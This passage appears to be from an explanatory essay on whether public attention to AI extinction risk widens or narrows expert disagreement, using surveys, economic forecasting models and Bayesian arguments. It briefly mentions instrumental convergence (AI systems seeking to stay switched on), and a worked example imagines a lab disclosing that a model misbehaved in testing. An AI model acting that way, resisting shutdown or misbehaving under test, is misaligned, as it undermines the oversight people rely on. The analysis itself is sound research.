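# How public attention to AI risk affects disagreement among experts

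## What does it mean for experts to disagree about AI risk, and what counts as attention?

AI risk means the chance that artificial intelligence causes severe harm. The gravest harms under discussion are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future, and people who work on AI give very different odds for them. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. Some well-known individuals disagree even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe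 at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

Until 2023, the argument about AI risk was mostly among specialists. In May of that year, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had more than 125 million views according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and more than 170 million by a later count. No study appears to have tested directly whether attention on this scale brings AI experts' opinions together or drives them apart, so the evidence comes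 from neighbouring fields and from repeated surveys.

There is a decent case that public attention narrows disagreement among experts. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least familiar respondents were also the least worried. If people disagree because some don't know the arguments, publicity should help by leaving more of them working from the same facts. But the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

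On the other hand, publicity can widen the visible range of opinion just by giving people a reason to speak. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman opens a sceptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), with the 2023 statement and Coxon's thread. Klainerman argues that no AI system has come close to showing self-sustaining improvement, and considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. The thread also drew responses from the other side. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic, who replied to Coxon with a personal estimate of the risk above 10% within the next decade. Perhaps neither Klainerman nor Hubinger changed their mind.

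Public attention may also harden positions, because people who have taken a side in public have something to lose by changing their position. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field also describes an online debate that has become tribal, with labels like "doomer" and "accelerationist".

### Disagreement and uncertainty

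Disagreement, or dispersion, is the spread of estimates across people at one time. Uncertainty is the spread of one person's probability distribution. Ten experts who all expect AI to assist with about 20% of work hours, but say it could easily be 5% or 60%, agree with each other and are very uncertain. If each were sure of a different figure, they would disagree without being uncertain.

An identity from statistics, the law of total variance, ties the two together. Suppose each of $N$ forecasters has a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Pool them, giving each forecaster equal weight, and the variance of the pool is

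$$V = U + D, \qquad U = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_N^2}{N}, \qquad D = \frac{(\mu_1 - m)^2 + \dots + (\mu_N - m)^2}{N}$$

Here $U$ is the average uncertainty, $D$ is the disagreement, and $m$ is the average of the forecasters' means. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies this split to inflation forecasts and credits it to Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987). If two forecasters have central estimates of 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, average uncertainty contributes 25 to the variance and disagreement contributes 100, or 80% of the total. If their central estimates are 18% and 22%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, disagreement makes up about 4% of the total.

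The best figures for AI come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. For many questions, the experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's forecasts, pooled the curves and split the variance into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Across all such questions in the first three waves, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

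That even split is an average, and the shares change with the forecast horizon. In forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, while the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. Disagreement alone would therefore give a standard deviation of roughly 3 points for 2025 and 15 for 2030. The split also depends on curves fitted to three numbers from the middle of each distribution, so their tails are guesswork. And because the questions concern AI's progress and adoption, the result may not apply to the chance of catastrophe.

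Extinction either happens or doesn't, so we can count it as 1 or 0. A person who gives it probability $p$ then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and the pooled variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the mean answer. Kauk gives the 1,321 researchers' answers a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23.0 points. The pooled variance is therefore 0.136, of which disagreement, measured by the variance of the answers, makes up 0.053, or about 39%. The remaining 61% is the uncertainty that individual researchers expressed by answering something other than 0% or 100%.

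Economists have long argued about whether forecasters' disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) gives one reason for caution, using a model in which two people forecast a quantity that drifts around a long-run average. They use the same method but last looked at the quantity on different dates. If both looked recently, their forecasts differ because the quantity moved between the two dates. If both looked long ago, they fall back on the long-run average, so they agree even though each is about as unsure as possible. The researchers call this "stale consensus".

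Applied to AI, the model suggests that a burst of news could make experts more confident in their views and push those views further apart, simply because they had all looked at the question again. But this result depends on experts having a long-run average to fall back on, and it is hard to say what that would be for AI.

In Kauk's data on AI models, the two quantities moved in opposite directions. The standard deviation across models fell from 5.5 points for those released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 for later ones, while newer models tended to give a higher upper limit for the risk. These estimates are not expert judgments and probably echo published polls, so they illustrate little beyond the arithmetic.

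### Four ways to measure the spread

The most common measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of people's estimates, which is the square root of the second term in the formula above. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) uses it for the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The standard deviation gives extreme answers a lot of weight, so in Grace's survey it is 23 percentage points even though half the researchers answered 5% or less.

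The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentile answers. For the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the experts' central forecasts had quartiles of 9% and 30%, a range of 21 points. Because the measure ignores the extremes, a fringe can grow from 5% of the sample to 20% and hardly change it.

Press coverage tends to report the share of experts whose risk estimates are above some threshold. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports from Grace's survey that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. This kind of figure is easy to understand but a poor measure of spread, because a group split evenly between 9% and 11% produces the same figure as a group split evenly between 0% and 100%.

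The fourth measure is the spread in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point can be a large difference of opinion.

The choice among these measures can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose two camps of equal size start at 1% and 10%, then move to 5% and 25% after some years of publicity.

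| Measure | Before | After | Disagreement has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range (here, the gap between the camps) | 9 points | 20 points | widened |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | 10 points | widened |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.40 | 1.85 | narrowed |
| Share answering 10% or more | 50% | 50% | stayed the same |

In the third row, the camps start at 1% and 10%, or odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. These odds differ by a factor of 11, whose natural logarithm is 2.40. Afterwards the odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 6.33, whose natural logarithm is 1.85. The cautious camp multiplied its odds by about five and the worried camp by three, so, measured in ratios, the cautious camp moved further towards the worried camp than the worried camp moved away.

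Percentage points are better for making decisions. If a disaster would do a fixed amount of damage, the expected loss is proportional to its probability, so camps at 5% and 25% have more to disagree about when setting a budget than camps at 1% and 10%. Log-odds are better for studying how people learn. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't multiplies everyone's odds by four. Camps at 1% and 10% would move to about 4% and 31%. Although they saw the same evidence and agreed on its weight, the gap between them would triple in percentage points. In log-odds it would stay the same. So when general concern rises from a low base, the gap in percentage points should grow even if nobody's reasoning has diverged.

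Log-odds are undefined at 0%, an answer that a fair number of AI researchers give, so an analyst has to drop those people or assign them some small probability, and this choice can change the result. Log-odds also treat the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as nearly as large as the step from 1% to 10%, but respondents probably don't choose between tiny probabilities that carefully.

Experts who estimate AI risk are often estimating different things, since two people who both say that AI is dangerous can have quite different dangers in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. Random picking would have given every area 12.5%, so there was some clustering, but no area came near a majority.

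### Whose attention?

Attention is the amount of notice a subject gets, and the word is of little use without saying whose attention is meant. Public attention shows up in things like searches and views. Media attention shows up in coverage, and media salience is the prominence of a subject in the news relative to other subjects. Both public and media attention are hard to measure. Expert attention is the time experts spend on the evidence and arguments, which outsiders can't easily see.

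Models of learning mostly concern that last kind, while the available data mostly concern the public and the press, and the two may not move together. Field's survey went out more than a year after the 2023 statement, chiefly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A third of respondents had still either never heard of the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, or only heard of it. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Only about one in ten of those Field contacted replied, and people who answer a survey on AI safety are probably more interested in it than people who don't, so the profession as a whole may know less.

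Machine learning is a large field, and someone who works on image recognition has no professional need to study loss-of-control arguments. News stories also tend to report conclusions, such as a researcher's decision to resign in fear, without much of the reasoning. Safety researchers knew the arguments years before the press did, so a wave of coverage gives them no new reason to change their views. Expert opinion can also prompt coverage, as Coxon's thread did, and this could produce a correlation between coverage and expert concern.

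### Who counts as an expert, and whether they are the same people each time

Each study defines experts differently. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and Field accepted anyone with a published paper or a year of postgraduate work related to machine learning. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, and their 339 experts include more policy specialists (119) than computer scientists (76). They also recruited superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, and report their results separately.

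Who counts as an expert matters more for some questions than for others. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, and found much more disagreement within each group than between groups. On extinction, the choice of respondents can matter more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject before it began. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band, against 5% for the researchers in Grace's survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap must come from who chooses to attend such an event.

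Milder versions of this selection also affect expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Murphy and colleagues checked for a different bias and found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made no meaningful difference, though again the questions were about AI's progress, not extinction.

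Selection becomes a serious problem when comparing surveys from two dates. A repeated cross-section draws new people each time, whereas a panel questions the same people again. Suppose that in the first round of a repeated cross-section, 90 of 100 respondents put the risk at 5% and ten put it at 50%, which gives a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If publicity then makes worried researchers more likely to reply, so that the next sample has 70 people at 5% and 30 at 50%, the standard deviation rises to 20.6. This composition effect makes disagreement appear to grow even though nobody has changed their mind.

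A panel can separate the two explanations because it shows whose answers changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, matches 264 people's answers across nine months. A weakness of panels is that taking part every month means paying far more attention to AI forecasts than most colleagues do, whatever is in the news. The median expert in the first waves spent 44 minutes on each survey, and panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the results come out.

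## When does learning more bring experts together, and when does it push them apart?

A panel can show whose estimates moved, but not why learning would bring people closer together or push them further apart. Economists have studied this question for decades, because professional forecasters with access to the same statistics still publish different inflation forecasts. Their models, which were not built with AI in mind, start from information frictions, meaning any cost or limit that keeps people from knowing everything available. In some models, people look at the evidence only now and then, while in others they look all the time but see it imprecisely. In both kinds of model, a group that starts out agreeing will disagree more as its members begin to learn, and less once they have learned a lot.

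### Sticky information

In *Sticky Information versus Sticky Prices*, Mankiw and Reis (2002) tried to explain why inflation responds slowly to changes in monetary policy. They assumed that in each period a fixed share of firms learns the state of the economy and makes new plans, while the rest keep their old ones. Every firm has the same chance of updating, however long ago it last did so. Firms might behave like this because it takes resources to gather information or effort to work out what it implies. Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers (2004) pointed out in *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* that the assumption also produces disagreement, since people who updated at different times hold different forecasts.

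Suppose every expert starts with the estimate $x_0$, and that some new evidence would move anyone who studied it to $x_1$. Once a share $L$ of them have studied it, the average estimate is $x_0 + L(x_1 - x_0)$. The informed experts are a distance of $(1-L)(x_1-x_0)$ from that average, and the others are $L(x_1-x_0)$ from it on the opposite side. To get the variance across people, square both distances and weight them by the size of each group:

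$$L(1-L)^2(x_1-x_0)^2 + (1-L)L^2(x_1-x_0)^2 = L(1-L)(x_1-x_0)^2$$

The term $L(1-L)$ is zero when no experts or all experts have seen the evidence, and largest when half have. If the evidence raises an expert's risk estimate from 5% to 15%, the standard deviation of the estimates is 3 percentage points when a tenth of the experts have seen it, 5 points when half have, and 3 points again when nine tenths have. Measuring in log-odds would change the units, but disagreement would still peak at half because every estimate is one of two numbers.

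In this model, people update more often when they pay more attention, so disagreement goes through the same rise and fall in less time. Mankiw and colleagues found that an updating rate of 10% a month, or one update about every ten months, best reproduced the ups and downs of disagreement among economists in a long-running survey. The table compares that rate with one twice as high, using the example above.

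| Months since the evidence appeared | Spread if 10% update each month | Spread if 20% update each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

A researcher who surveyed the experts three months after the evidence appeared would conclude that attention had driven them apart, but would conclude the opposite from a survey at six months. So we can't settle the question with a pair of surveys unless we know roughly how far the news had spread at each date.

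Something like this happened to American households around 1980. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, when inflation was 11%, and brought it down to 4% over the next three years. Households' inflation expectations, which the University of Michigan surveys regularly, fell slowly, and their distribution flattened and developed two humps. The sticky-information model also produces two humps, one of people who have noticed the new policy and one of people who still expect the old inflation rate. The humps merge as more people catch up. Mankiw and colleagues concede that the model's predictions are too sharp, because everyone in it who updated on the same date has the same expectations.

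That sharpness is a serious limit for AI risk, where people who follow the subject full time still give very different estimates. Published estimates may also lag behind what people believe. In Mankiw and Reis's original model, a firm that has learned of a fall in demand hardly changes its price until many other firms have learned of it too, because it doesn't want its price to be far from theirs. If AI researchers are similarly reluctant to stray far from their colleagues' estimates, the spread of published estimates would at first understate the spread of beliefs.

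### Noisy information

Noisy-information models make the other assumption, that people update constantly but from signals, meaning evidence that points towards the truth with some error. Robert Lucas proposed an early version in the 1970s. He imagined producers on separate islands who each see only the local price and have to guess what is happening to prices everywhere else. Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford developed the idea in the early 2000s.

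A public signal, such as a published survey or a government report, reaches everyone in the same form. A private signal, such as the result of an unpublished experiment or a conversation with someone inside an AI company, is particular to one person. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal is usually close to the truth.

Suppose everyone starts with the same belief, of precision $h$. Everyone then sees a public signal of precision $p$, and each person $i$ sees a private signal of precision $s$ whose error is independent of everyone else's. Bayes' rule for bell-shaped distributions tells each person to average the three sources, weighting each by its precision:

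$$\text{estimate}_i = \frac{h \times \text{starting belief} + p \times \text{public signal} + s \times \text{private signal}_i}{h+p+s}$$

Only the private signal differs from person to person. Its variance is $1/s$, and it enters the estimate with the weight $s/(h+p+s)$. Variances scale with the square of the weight, so the variance of estimates across people is

$$\left(\frac{s}{h+p+s}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{s} = \frac{s}{(h+p+s)^2}$$

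For a probability such as AI risk, this applies better to log-odds than to percentage points, because a bell curve has no limits and a probability must lie between 0% and 100%. The table holds $h+p$ at 1 and increases how much people learn privately.

| Precision of private signals ($s$) | Weight each person puts on them | Disagreement (variance across people) | Each person's own uncertainty (variance) |
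|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Everybody knows more in each row than in the row above, yet disagreement rises before it falls. The formula is each person's uncertainty, $1/(h+p+s)$, multiplied by the private share of that person's information, $s/(h+p+s)$. Private learning reduces the uncertainty and raises the private share. The rise in the private share has the larger effect until $s = h+p$, when people rely on their own evidence as much as on everything they hold in common. After that, the fall in uncertainty has the larger effect, so disagreement falls.

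The variance also equals $w(1-w)/(h+p)$, where $w$ is the weight on private evidence. The sticky-information model has the same curve, but there $w$ is a share of people rather than a share of each person's judgment.

Public signals, by contrast, always reduce disagreement because they lower both a person's uncertainty and the private share. With $h$ and $s$ both at 1, the variance across people is 0.25 without a public signal, 0.11 when $p$ is 1, and 0.04 when $p$ is 3.

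An expert who gets interested in AI risk will read the public reports and also make private inquiries. If attention raises the precision of public evidence, $p$, and of private evidence, $s$, in the same proportion, disagreement grows until the combined new evidence is as precise as the experts' starting belief, then shrinks. Experts with a vague starting belief would reach that point quickly.

It would help to know how much of what AI experts know is shared. Researchers can work this out for analysts who forecast company earnings. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) expresses the dispersion of analysts' forecasts and the error of the average forecast in terms of how uncertain the analysts are and how far they share a common belief. Dispersion and error are both observable, so researchers can calculate the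 other two from them. But the method needs an outcome to compare with the forecast, and for human extinction there won't be a usable one.

How a survey measures disagreement also matters. In the formula above, a more volatile world lowers $h$, because the common starting belief is a poorer guide, and this widens the spread of estimates. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar model but gets the opposite result, with bigger shocks raising uncertainty and lowering disagreement. The difference seems to come from the paper's index, which is highest when consumers split evenly between those who think the economy is getting better and those who think it is getting worse. A big enough shock pushes nearly everyone to the same side, so the index falls even if people differ widely over the size of the change. A poll that asked AI experts only whether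 the danger was growing would likewise miss disagreement over how much it was growing.

*Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* drops the earlier assumption that everyone in the group is equally well informed. Its model has two kinds of analyst, experienced ones with precise private signals and inexperienced ones who rely on public information. When experienced analysts are rare, adding more of them raises dispersion, because their forecasts differ more from the common view. This suggests that publicity could widen the spread of opinion in a field by turning a few generalists into specialists while most of their colleagues keep repeating what they read in the news.

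### Rational inattention

In both kinds of model, the modeler decides how much people learn. Rational inattention instead assumes that people decide for themselves, by weighing the effort of learning against its value. *Household Disagreement about Expected Inflation* (Fofana, Patzelt and Reis, 2024) describes a puzzle that this assumption offers a way to explain. Disagreement among households hasn't shrunk over the past thirty years, even though anyone with an internet connection can now find the current inflation rate in seconds. The paper's explanation is that information has become easy to get but still takes effort to absorb. The main arguments about AI risk are also free online, but many machine-learning researchers haven't read them.

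Pfäuti (2021), in *Inflation*, derives how much attention people should pay when they want to forecast inflation accurately but find information costly:

$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{c}{2\rho^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is attention, the share of an inflation surprise that people build into their estimates, and $c$ is the effort of getting information relative to the harm from being wrong. The volatility of inflation is $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how long its movements last. Attention increases when mistakes do more harm, when inflation is more volatile and when its movements last longer. When these are low enough, attention is zero. Pfäuti estimates that professional forecasters' attention fell from 0.70 before 1990 to 0.41 afterwards, as US inflation became more stable. A different estimation method gives 0.44 and 0.22, so the fall is better established than the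 level.

The formula also applies to disagreement. If people's errors are independent of one another, the variance of forecasts across people is $\rho^2\sigma^2 a(1-a)$, which is again hump-shaped in $a$. But the hump's consequences depend on why attention rose.

When the stakes rise while the world stays equally volatile, with $\rho$ and $\sigma^2$ both at 1, disagreement first grows and then shrinks. If $c$ is 2, nobody pays attention and everyone keeps the same starting belief, so there is no disagreement. Doubling the stakes halves $c$ to 1, which raises attention to 0.5 and the variance across people to 0.25. Doubling them again raises attention to 0.75 but lowers the variance to 0.19.

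If the stakes stay fixed, with $c$ at 1, people disagree more as the world becomes more volatile. As $\sigma^2$ goes from 1 to 2 to 4, attention rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, and the variance across people rises from 0.25 to 0.38 to 0.44. The variance keeps rising towards a ceiling of 0.5. People stop learning once their remaining uncertainty is too small to be worth reducing. In a more volatile world, they have to rely more on their own noisy signals to get to that point, which pushes them further apart.

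For AI, it may matter whether experts are paying more attention because they think more is at stake or because the technology is changing faster. Both have probably happened since 2023. If faster change is the main cause, this model gives no reason to expect their disagreement to narrow later.

### Chiang's paradox

*Attention and a Paradox of Uncertainty* (Chiang, 2022) describes an effect that can increase disagreement even among people who already pay a fair amount of attention. In its model, many people each produce one good without knowing how productive the economy is, and they can pay for a more precise private signal about it. Each person's good is worth more when others produce more, so everyone wants to produce more when they expect others to. People pay more attention when they expect hard times, because mistakes do more harm when income is low.

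Paying more attention reduces the errors in people's signals, which brings their forecasts together, but it also makes people act more on those signals, which spreads the forecasts out. Chiang adds that total output depends on what everyone does. If everyone responds more strongly to their own signal, output swings more, and each person is less sure what the others will do. As a result, people may be more uncertain about output even though they have learned more about productivity.

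Let $w$ be the weight people put on their private signal, $r$ how strongly each producer responds directly to productivity, and $k$, between 0 and 1, how strongly each responds to everyone else's production. In the one-period version of the model, the standard deviation of output forecasts across people is proportional to

$$\sqrt{w(1-w)}\left(1 + \frac{r\,w}{1-k\,w}\right)$$

The square root is the hump-shaped curve from the noisy-information model, and the bracket is the feedback. The bracket grows with the weight $w$, so the peak occurs at a higher $w$. When Chiang fitted a fuller version of the model to US data, $w$ averaged 0.54, $k$ was 0.78 and $r$ was about 3.1. With those values of $k$ and $r$, raising $w$ from 0.54 to 0.70 brings forecasts of productivity about 8% closer together but spreads forecasts of output about 37% further apart. Feedback moves the peak from a weight of 0.5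 to about 0.87.

Chiang then asked how much of the variation in real forecasters' disagreement this could explain. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts of economic growth every quarter, and the standard deviation of the spread among them is 37% of the spread's long-run average. The model gives 32% when only attention varies, 18% when only the size of productivity shocks varies, and 52% when both vary, which is too high.

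Those figures depend on how much attention rises in bad times, and the evidence for that is weak. Chiang inferred the rise from how much less forecasters lag behind events when output is below trend. The estimated change in that lag is −0.24 (standard error 0.26), so the data are also compatible with no change. When bad times are defined as recessions instead, the estimate is −0.57 (standard error 0.32), which is slightly more convincing.

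Whether the effect carries over to AI risk depends on how people's reactions change the risk itself. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments do, so experts must guess how others will respond to the technology as well as study it. If alarm about AI leads mostly to precautions, they offset the danger, and Chiang's feedback runs in reverse and pulls estimates together. But if alarm leads governments to race each other for an advantage, the race adds to the danger and estimates should spread. Experts disagree about which is more likely.

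### Agreement from stale information

The two-forecaster model of Shrestha and colleagues, in which people who last looked at a drifting quantity long ago all fall back on its long-run average, also has a formula. Suppose one person looked $m$ periods ago and another looked $g$ periods before that. The expected squared difference between their forecasts is

$$D = S^2\rho^{2m}(1-\rho^{2g})$$

where $S^2$ is the long-run variance of the quantity and $\rho$ is the fraction of any departure from the average that survives each period. Set $S^2$ to 1 and $\rho$ to 0.8. If the two people looked one and three periods ago, their uncertainties are 0.36 and 0.74, and the expected squared difference is 0.38. If they looked four and six periods ago, their uncertainties are 0.83 and 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, and the difference is down to 0.10. Someone who saw only the forecasts would probably guess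 that the second pair knew more.

Suppose everyone in a large group has the same chance of seeing the true value in any period, and that chance rises as they all look more often. With $\rho$ still at 0.8, the expected variance of forecasts across the group is as follows.

| Chance of looking in each period | Disagreement if the quantity returns to an average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.16 |
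| 25% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.03 |

If a group looks at the quantity every four periods instead of every twenty, its disagreement doubles, although its members are much better informed. The result changes if the quantity has no average to return to, as in a random walk, where each movement is permanent. Each person's forecast then stays at the value they last saw, and those old values can be far apart, so looking more often always brings people together.

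Shrestha and colleagues also ask whether well-informed people would identify themselves. In their model, someone can pay to prove that their information is fresh, which is worthwhile only if the cost is below $D$. At a cost of 0.20, the person who looked one period ago would pay, but the person who looked four periods ago wouldn't, because being slightly less out of date is worth too little. So when everybody's information is old, nobody has a reason to reveal its age, and an outsider can't tell informed agreement from uninformed agreement.

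For AI risk, a shared default answer could take the place of the long-run average. The median of 5% in Grace's survey is the kind of low round number one would expect both from people who had never thought hard about the question and from people who had but weren't worried. Surveys could separate the two groups by asking respondents when they last studied the subject.

People can also come to agree more while knowing less, because good public information gives them less reason to do their own research. Suppose that in the noisy-information model $h+p$ and private precision $s$ both start at 1, so each person's uncertainty is 0.50 and the variance across people is 0.25. If a widely read report raises $p$ by 0.5 and people respond by letting $s$ fall to 0.25, each person's uncertainty rises to 0.57 while the variance across people falls to 0.08. This could happen in a field where everyone quotes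 the same survey.

### Where experts start and what they share

The hump came from groups that began in agreement, and AI experts began far apart. The noisy-information model can handle this. Take a group whose estimates have variance $D$ and whose members each have an uncertainty of variance $U$. If everyone receives a new private signal of precision $q$, the variance of their estimates becomes

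$$\frac{D + qU^2}{(1+qU)^2}$$

The $qU^2$ in the numerator is the new disagreement caused by differences between private signals. The denominator reflects everyone giving less weight to their old estimate. A little private evidence increases disagreement when $D$ is less than half of $U$ and reduces it when $D$ is more than half of $U$. If everyone receives the same new signal, the $qU^2$ term disappears and disagreement can only fall.

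Suppose each expert's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points, and new evidence arrives that is as precise as everything they already knew.

| Spread of estimates at the start | After private evidence | After shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |

Front-page news is shared information almost by definition, so it should narrow disagreement among experts who take it in, provided that it contains evidence and they agree on what the evidence means. Attention also leads people to gather private information, for example by running their own tests or talking to colleagues at AI companies.

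We can roughly check which side of the threshold experts are on for forecasts of AI progress. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, $D$ and $U$ were about equal on average. Even for forecasts of AI-assisted work hours for 2025, where uncertainty clearly outweighed disagreement, $D$ was just above half of $U$. By this rule, more learning of either kind should bring these experts together. However, this assumes their stated uncertainty is accurate, and the questions were not about catastrophe.

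However, the same figures are also evidence against the model. If experts had started from a common belief and differed only in their private signals, disagreement would equal uncertainty times the private share of their information. Disagreement could then never exceed uncertainty, and could equal it only if experts shared almost no information. Yet they read many of the same papers and use the same AI systems. Unless experts are overconfident, which would make $U$ too small, much of their disagreement must come from different starting beliefs or different interpretations of the same evidence. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, reached a similar conclusion about economic forecasters, whose differences persist over time and are largest at long horizons, where private information is of little use.

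## Why can the same news lead two experts to opposite conclusions?

Different starting beliefs alone are not enough to keep experts in permanent disagreement. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of evidence can each be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will converge, provided that neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

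QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic starts out as if they had seen one head in nine flips, and an optimist as if they had seen eight. After $n$ real flips with $k$ heads, the sceptic expects heads with probability $(1+k)/(9+n)$ and the optimist with probability $(8+k)/(9+n)$, so the gap between them is $7/(9+n)$ regardless of the results. The gap is 78 percentage points before the first flip, 24 after 20 flips, 6 after 100 and about 1 after 600. But if the sceptic were certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the optimist certain of 70%, no number of flips would change either estimate.

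The coin is an easy case because people can flip it hundreds of times, and everyone agrees that a head is evidence that the coin favors heads. AI experts have much less evidence, and they disagree about what it means.

### How one disclosure can move people apart

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both give a 10% chance that alignment is hard enough for advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI lab then discloses that one of its models misbehaved during testing. Ana thinks such a disclosure is twice as likely if alignment is hard, say a 40% chance in any year against 20% if it isn't. Ben thinks it is half as likely if alignment is hard, say 15% against 30%, because a lab can only disclose what its oversight catches, so he takes the disclosure as evidence that oversight works.

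Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, Ana doubles her odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, and Ben halves his to 1 to 18, or 5%. Each further disclosure of the same weight would move their estimates further apart.

| Disclosures so far | Ana | Ben | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 5% | 13 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.7% | 28 | 2.8 |
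| 3 | 47% | 1.4% | 46 | 4.2 |

Because Ana and Ben weigh the evidence differently, their disagreement grows with each report, whether measured in probability or in log-odds. The changes in the later rows are probably too large, though. If three labs reported the same kind of failure for the same reason, Ana and Ben would learn less from the second and third reports than from the first.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove when the same evidence pushes two people further apart in opposite directions, which can happen without either making a mistake. The condition depends on each person's likelihood ratio, which is the probability they give the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability they give it if the claim is false. The two move apart in this way exactly when the ratio is below 1 for the person who finds the claim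 less likely and above 1 for the other. If they start out finding the claim equally likely, the ratios only need to fall on opposite sides of 1.

Nielsen and Stewart also show how the result of a coin toss can make two people who gave the same estimate disagree. Suppose one person thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and the other thinks it has a 90% chance. Both are asked how likely it is that either the claim is true and a fair coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails. Both answer 50%. Once the coin has landed heads, the question is whether the claim is true, so their answers become 10% and 90%. They already disagreed about the claim, but their answers to the original question didn't show it. In the same way, Ana and Ben's matching estimates of 10% hide a disagreement about how labs find and report misbehaviour. A survey that asked only for their risk estimates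 would have recorded perfect agreement, making it look as if the news had caused their disagreement.

### Learning what the evidence means

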